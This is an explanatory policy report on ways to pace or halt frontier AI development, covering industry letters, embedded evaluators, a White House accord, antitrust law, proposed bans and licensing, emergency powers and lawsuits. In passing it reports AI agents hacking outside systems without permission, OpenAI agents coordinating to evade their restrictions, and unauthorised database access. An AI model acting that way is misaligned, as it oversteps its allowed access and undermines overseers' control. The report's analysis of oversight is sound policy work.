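A limit on the rate of progress would go further, because it would apply even when no model had failed a test. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 argued that society may need more time, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

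The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi put the total at 1,224 and reproduced a count by company from the first evening, which showed 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). Elon Musk's xAI was absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

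The letter didn't commit its signatories to anything, so it is better evidence of what people inside the companies fear than of what the companies will do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, accused the letter of "softpedaling". He thinks talk of security measures and oversight makes the problem sound manageable, and that neither would contain a self-improving superintelligence. thezvi defends the wording as about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories.

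On 12 September the heads of rival companies went further and said the industry should slow down. After Amodei called for pacing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Musk also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which Berkowitz describes as a major customer for Musk's data centres.

Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". No such limit followed, but Anthropic acted on its own by waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build the next and by delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training.

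The 14-day wait slows Anthropic fairly little. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days. Anthropic gives up less than that because its researchers can keep working with older models. Rivals cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping to the wait, since everything involved happens on Anthropic's own computers.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei wants them to check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

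Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for others, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. Altman called it a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. This is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract employees and customers. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join.

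It is easy to check whether evaluators are present, but harder to check whether a company shows them everything that matters. By letting them in, the company mainly gives up secrecy and risks embarrassment. Evaluators do not slow AI down by themselves, but they could tell a rival whether a developer had paused a training run or was respecting a 14-day wait. A coordinated pause would need this kind of assurance.

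### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

The two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

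- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
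- An independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Hugging Face attack and other recent incidents had prompted the concern about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start and not "the only thing that we will ever do", as reported in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

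None of the four layers requires a company to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord also leaves companies free to decide how much oversight they face. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That reading is generous because an auditor who checks a list of controls may see far less than someone who works in the building every day. Still, the accord got six competitors to accept, in principle, outside audits, which cost a company much less than delaying a model.

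### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from cooperating at the public's expense. If rivals agree to produce less, customers have fewer choices and usually pay more. A joint pause looks much like such an agreement, whatever its purpose. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the problem under American law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that decides on its own to stop has made no agreement, so it faces little risk under Section 1. Courts usually judge agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic example, and a promise between AI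 companies not to develop or release models could well count as one.

Companies might lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with them.

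A company's lawyers may not want to test in court whether such an agreement breaks antitrust law. A lawsuit could last years, and a company that lost could have to pay three times the damages. Customers could bring class actions, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead finds that the legal risk varies between them.

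| Version of the scheme | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with each developer deciding for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A promise that developers make to each other | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output |
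| Legal requirement | A law | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause work also make it legally dangerous. Rivals would trust a pause more if it came with firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, inspections and penalties for cheating, but each of these helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Less ambitious cooperation, such as testing models together or sharing safety findings, probably carries less antitrust risk because it need not limit what anyone sells. But Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may still discourage it.

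Altman says that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. They can both be right, because a company can invite evaluators, delay a model or move researchers to alignment on its own, but it needs legal protection when it promises a rival that it will stop if the rival does too. In June, Anthropic offered to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If they accepted, the resulting agreement would need that protection.

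The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. They could help by publishing guidance on when the rule of reason should apply to a safety pause. This would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but states and customers could still sue.

An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from those lawsuits as well, but it would not require any developer to join a pause. Felstead wants any protection to be narrow, with conditions that prevent companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

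A president's approval alone does not give companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune merely because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. If the signatories of the White House accord later agreed at their regular meetings to limit training, the president's signature on the accord would probably not protect them.

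Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. It is unclear whether a pause in AI development would qualify.

### Whether the leading companies should write the rules

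An agreement to slow down could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, and Dave Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, object to letting the leading firms write the rules. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case to "stop open source" and to concentrate power in Anthropic. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says readers should be wary when someone with so much money at stake in AI demands more regulation.

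A reply from Anthropic's side, reproduced by The Code/X Archive, says the company tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. California's AI safety law SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts developers below a $500 million threshold. In pacing, too, Anthropic would prefer to limit only the very best models and leave alone the companies that are catching up.

Anthropic would lose part of its lead under a limit of this kind, so it is hard to see it as a plan to crush competitors. The complaint about open source is stronger. Any developer that joined Alaga and Schuett's scheme would have to stop publishing the weights of its frontier models, which would hurt companies whose business depends on open models much more than it would hurt Anthropic. The leading firms would also have a great deal of influence if they decided which models count as frontier models,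 or as similar to a dangerous one. If an outside body made those decisions instead, that would answer much of the objection while still allowing a slowdown.

### Investors and companies that do not join

Investors may not tolerate a long delay. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But the company went public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, and now has many more shareholders who expect growth. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may legally weigh its mission against profit, which allows them to slow down but does not require it. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which spares it some of this pressure for now.

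Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggests judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, partly by how long they have gone without a crash. If investors did this, a delay for safety might even raise a company's value. So far, companies have mostly competed to build the most capable model.

Companies outside an agreement limit what its members can achieve. The White House accord, for example, covers no Chinese developer. Suppose a group of leading companies is one year ahead of the best company outside it, and all are advancing at the same speed. If the group slows down or stops completely, the outsider eventually overtakes it and reaches each new level of capability one year later than the group would have. The group can therefore delay the frontier by at most one year. The delay could be longer if the outsider depends on copying the leaders, because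 it would then slow down too.

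## Laws that would forbid, license or slow development

Unlike a voluntary promise, a law binds every developer in the country. In the low-risk version of the earlier worked example, a developer gains by racing unless it expects a penalty worth more than 0.34. Companies can't lawfully impose such a penalty on each other, but a government can fine a company, close it down or imprison its managers. A law also reduces how much developers need to trust each other, because a developer with three rivals has to judge only whether the government will enforce the law, rather than what each rival intends. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem.

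Congress has not passed a law to forbid, license or slow the development of AGI or superintelligence. The main proposals would ban superintelligence, require a licence to build advanced AI, let officials block dangerous models, or make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one.

### The Sanders bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders had announced it on 3 September, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

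The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its full staff and written its rules. After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

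*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break or evade the ban or the pause. The sponsors compare these prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

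A company that expects to be dissolved if caught has more to lose than it could earn from one model, so even a moderate chance of detection might deter it. The plan for ending the pause is weaker. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but a department of AI could take longer because it would have to recruit scarce experts whom the companies also want, whereas Homeland Security took over existing agencies. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving lenient rules.

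The sponsors argue that they are only holding companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. In the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a deal with China to end the race, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

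The bill did not yet have a number when it was unveiled, and Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Milder bills win support from both parties more easily. The day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary.

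### Whether a law can define superintelligence

The sponsors' summary of 3 September covered any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill of 23 September instead covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier wording would have banned AGI as well. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

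Even the later wording sets the limit fairly low, closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI than to the Future of Life Institute's much more demanding description of superintelligence. It also leaves open which humans a system should be compared with. A system that beats the average professional on 70 tests out of 100, but the best expert on only 20, would be a superintelligence by the first comparison but not by the second. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a company facing dissolution would ask them to.

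The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes the fear much better, but nobody can test for it directly. Evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or copy itself.

The bill would also ban systems with certain lesser abilities, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. Evaluators can look for these today, but they might find them in too many systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection is serious, since the sponsors cite the OpenAI agents that coordinated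 to evade their restrictions in July. People who think current models are too dangerous may welcome a ban that covers those models, but it would go much further than the bill's title suggests.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists one cosponsor from each party. The bill also defines superintelligence, requiring long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance, but it avoids part of the difficulty by using a simpler threshold for advanced AI. According to Congress Docket, that threshold is training with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Secretary of Energy may replace it with another definition if Congress approves.

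A workable ban probably needs a limit that inspectors can measure, set safely below superintelligence, and an agency that can adjust it as methods improve. Legislators would then not have to define exactly where superintelligence begins, but the limit would also stop some harmless systems.

### Licences before training and before release

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not proceed until a regulator is satisfied, whereas under a ban prosecutors must show that a system is illegal. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to require licences both before development and before release, with companies guaranteeing that their systems are controllable and safe. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, also wants companies to be liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives in serious cases. Countries would halt work on the most dangerous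 capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, and bar from their markets any company that could not meet basic safety requirements.

People often compare licensing AI development to the approval of drugs and aircraft. An American drug company needs permission before it tests a new drug on people, and again before it sells the drug. An aircraft manufacturer must get the Federal Aviation Administration to certify a design before airlines can carry passengers in it. In both industries a company can do a great deal of research before it needs approval. Requiring a license before development is stricter, and closer to the rules for nuclear power, under which a company needs permission before it builds a reactor.

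There is a good reason to regulate AI more strictly than drugs, since an untested drug does no harm while it sits in a laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a regulator that first saw the model shortly before its release would have been too late to prevent the attack.

The hard part of licensing is deciding what would earn a licence. Alignment is unsolved, so a regulator that took the Future of Life Institute's wording literally would have to refuse every application for a system more capable than its developers. Licensing would then amount to a ban, though one that could end without a new law once somebody solved alignment. If the regulator accepted weaker evidence, the effect of licensing would depend on how far it lowered the standard.

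Before training, a regulator also could not examine the new model's behaviour, though it could examine the developer's security, monitoring plans and results from its previous model. One remedy would be to license a training run in stages. For example, a developer might get permission to use a quarter of the planned compute, and then have to pass tests on the unfinished model before using more.

Review could also be slow. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American and European systems. A review of that length would outlast many generations of models. Supporters of a stop might welcome the delay, but this would be an odd way to get it, because its length would depend on how busy the regulator was.

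Liability, the institute's other demand, would make developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to slow down without an official having to decide anything in advance. But courts can award damages only after the harm has happened, and a company can lose no more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is far too small for a disaster that kills millions, and nobody could sue if everyone died. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore regards liability as vital but insufficient on its own. Amodei also wants both regulation and liability, and would not exempt a company from lawsuits simply because it had complied with safety rules.

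### Testing, with the power to block a model

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported laws that made companies disclose more, because Amodei thought legislators would probably aim binding rules at the wrong risks while nobody knew what form the dangers would take. In June 2026 he concluded that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules, and proposed a system based on aviation regulation.

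Under this proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

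A government agency could test models itself, or it could authorise private organisations to do the testing and then inspect those organisations, an arrangement known as a regulatory market. Private testers might be quicker and easier to recruit, but if developers can choose and pay them, a lenient tester will attract more customers. The agency's inspections would have to be strict enough to prevent this.

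This design is easier to put into law than licensing because it requires no guarantee of safety. Officials would act on evidence about a particular model, but that evidence might be incomplete, since a test can miss a danger that nobody thought to look for. If the government must show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, each missed danger makes release more likely.

A more basic weakness is that blocking a release does not stop training. Hawley's bill, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, defines "deploy" as to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". If a model failed its biological weapons test and the government blocked its release under that definition, the developer would lose the income from selling it but might still have thousands of copies working on the next model. To prevent this, the blocking power would need to cover internal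 use.

Amodei accepts that these rules may not be enough for long. If the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aircraft, he writes, more aggressive measures may be necessary, but legislators should not get ahead of the evidence. Supporters of a ban would answer that if legislators wait for that evidence, it may be too late to act on it, especially since Congress, as Amodei complains, can take several years to pass a law.

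### A speed limit set by law

By November 2026 Amodei wanted legislation to go further. The second pacing essay outlines five principles for a law:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Developers must submit to testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside each company.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law paces the frontier of AI.

The speed limit is the more specific of the last two proposals. It would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

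The effect of a wait depends on how quickly AI is improving AI. The table below uses invented figures for a developer that can build its next model in 120, 30 or 10 days with the help of its newest one. It shows how long the work would take if staff achieved nothing during the wait.

| Time needed with the newest model's help | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
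| 120 days | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 70 days | 100 days |

A 60-day wait makes the slowest case take one and a half times as long and the fastest case seven times as long. The limit therefore has little effect while people still do much of the work, but a large effect if self-improvement becomes rapid, when outsiders would most need time to react.

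These figures are upper limits, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. If an older model could finish the 10-day job in 40 days, the developer would use it instead of waiting the full 60. Even so, no model could help build its successors until evaluators had been given two months to study it.

A law would have to define a new model. A developer could improve an existing model in many small steps and claim that none of them triggered the waiting period, or use an unfinished version before training officially ended. It could also describe its work as safety research, which presumably ought to continue during the waiting period, although the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Evaluators inside the company would have a fair chance of noticing these evasions, so the fourth principle depends a good deal on the third. The size of the penalty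 also matters, since a small fine would be worth paying for a two-month lead.

Whether 60 or 90 days is enough depends on how much developers would learn in that time, which is also what supporters of pacing and supporters of a stop disagree about. Mowshowitz, the blogger quoted earlier as thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small.

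### What existing laws can do

These proposals go much further than the laws already in force or about to take effect. The table lists the main American state laws on frontier AI and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
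| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |

None of the three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, requires a developer to ask permission before training a model or to stop a training run. Amodei, whose company supported all three, classes them as transparency laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the dates and duties for California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audits.

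SB 53 could indirectly force a large developer to pause. The developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so any promise to pause in that framework is enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law was already in force in February 2026 but did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The maximum fine is also only $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

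New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition would have applied only to deployment, not to training. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

The EU has the strongest powers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that the Sanders bill uses for its pause. If the European Commission finds serious problems, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

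However, the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could order a company to withdraw a model from Europe, but not to stop training a stronger one in Texas. The threat of withdrawal might still discourage a company from spending billions on a model it could never sell to Europeans, but it would not deter a company from building a model it meant to keep for its own research.

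### Capture, relocation, preemption and military projects

Opponents of licensing worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency meant to regulate it. A licence to build advanced AI would be extremely valuable, and companies that already had one would want it to be hard for others to get. Fixed costs would also hurt small developers more. A $10 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. A high threshold, like the one in SB 53, can address this second problem by exempting small developers.

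Even with thresholds, a government with the power to license AI companies could reward its allies and punish its critics. Amodei therefore wants to restrict the blocking power to the four named dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Published test standards and a right of appeal would also help. These protections would slow the regulator down, which matters most if it has to stop a dangerous model quickly. Delay does less harm under licensing, because the developer has to wait for a decision.

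Another objection is that developers would move abroad. They could try, but a frontier developer needs enormous data centres, which take years to build, and would have to persuade its researchers to move. It would also want to keep its American customers, which is why the Future of Life Institute wants countries to exclude non-compliant companies from their markets. The EU's AI Act already applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based.

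Market access has less influence on developers that already have a large market at home, as Chinese companies do. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. To address this, the bill would make it American policy to seek such an agreement and would use export controls in the meantime. Amodei likewise thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument is decent for a 60-day wait but much weaker for a permanent ban, because an American lead of a year or two would run out.

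States could act without waiting for Congress, unless federal law overrides them. Companies would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose title begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, includes in that title a promise to end "interstate chaos" in regulation. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to block state AI laws without passing federal rules to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed that attempt and now argues that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would allow federal law to override states only on the specific matters it already covers.

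A federal ban on large training runs would have an advantage over a state ban, which might only drive the runs across the state's border. But for people who want to stop development, a weak federal law that overrode the states would be worse than no federal law, because it would remove the stronger state laws. A federal law that set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones would avoid this, and states could still regulate what companies sell to their residents.

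Military exemptions could undo a ban. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Sanders and Casar's summary describes a ban on any "person or entity" building superintelligence, but that wording may not cover the Pentagon. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a presumption that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. Legislators who want to cover government projects should therefore name them.

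Governments usually argue that they cannot give up a weapon that an enemy might build. But a military exemption would give the enemy government the same argument, because it could not tell whether American companies had stopped or had moved their best researchers to a secret project. An exemption would also leave the state with the most powerful AI, and Amodei warns that an automated army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. One compromise would let armed forces use existing AI but hold their training runs to the same limits as everybody else's, with checks by inspectors who have security clearances, though foreign governments would still have to decide whether to believe the inspectors.

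## Emergency orders, lawsuits and public refusal

Governments and the public can also pressure developers without a new statute. A president can use emergency and export laws, states and private groups can sue, and voters can keep data centres out of their towns. A presidential order can take effect within hours, while lawsuits usually take months or years. Local votes mainly affect unbuilt data centres.

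### What a president could order

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend two of the world's leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within a day. Three days after their release, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic suspended all access that evening (凤凰网科技, 2026, *美商务部长警告信曝光*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

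Lutnick relied on export-control law, which lets the government restrict civilian technology that a rival's military could use for intelligence. Such an order would be hard for a company to challenge in court, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the review that other agencies' decisions face. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) describes the order as "unprecedented".

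But the order restricted access to finished models, and Anthropic could still have trained a stronger one with American staff. A broader order could also bar foreign researchers from unreleased models, which would slow any company that employs many such researchers.

As written, the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, gives the president wider powers. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, make companies accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. A president who wanted to stop a training run could try to allocate the chips to other defence work. A loose precedent dates from 1942, when the government used a similar wartime power to close gold mines it considered inessential. The Supreme Court later held that it owed the owners no compensation. However, presidents have barely used the allocation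 power since the Korean War, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

A court would probably ask first whether Congress had clearly given the president this power. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are sceptical when officials claim vast authority from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Those tariffs rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt that either act would let a president force companies to submit their models for testing. An order to stop training would be even harder to justify. The company could also argue that its training choices are speech protected by the First Amendment,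 a question the courts have not settled.

Rozenshtein expects that a company would obey such an order under protest, because disobeying it is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend it. Judges can sometimes do so within days. A president could therefore probably halt a training run at once, but might struggle to keep it halted without help from Congress. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

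The government can also use the same powers to push a developer to be less careful. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The administration has shown little interest in ordering a stop. In an executive order of June 2026, it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026).

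### Nationalisation and a single state project

A government could instead take over the leading developers, perhaps merging them into a single state project. An American president would probably need Congress to authorise this. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure less than two months later because Congress had not authorised it. Lawfare reports that the Defense Production Act does not mention taking shares in companies, and much of the original act has lapsed. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Google's parent company alone would cost trillions of dollars.

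Nationalisation would end the race between the companies involved, because a single management would decide whether to train the next model, with no domestic rival to overtake it and no antitrust problem. Nationalisation could also simplify an international agreement, because if the United States and China each had one project, each government would have to judge only one rival. Governments may also weigh a catastrophe more heavily than companies do.

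On the other hand, China would probably see an American state project as a bid for military dominance and respond with its own. Secrecy would make this worse, because a rival government would find it harder to tell whether a classified project had stopped than whether companies that sell their models to the public had done so. A state project would also leave the government with the most powerful AI, as would exempting the military from a ban.

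In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard also points out a practical difficulty with tacit knowledge, the skills that researchers have but have never written down. A government can seize computers, but it can't easily make people do their best work. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to build superintelligence, but it hardly matters to one that wants to stop.

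Nationalisation therefore helps halt development mainly if the government already wants to stop and can prove to rival governments that it has. Otherwise it risks replacing a race between companies with a race between states, which is much harder to control.

### Lawsuits that ask a judge to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders ban in September.

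The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets judges order a company to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
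- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Hacking is already a crime, but no statute forbids building AGI. The plaintiffs therefore also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to health or property that affects many people at once.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also lists incidents from 2026, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

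The plaintiffs first have to show they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits have a reasonable chance on this point.

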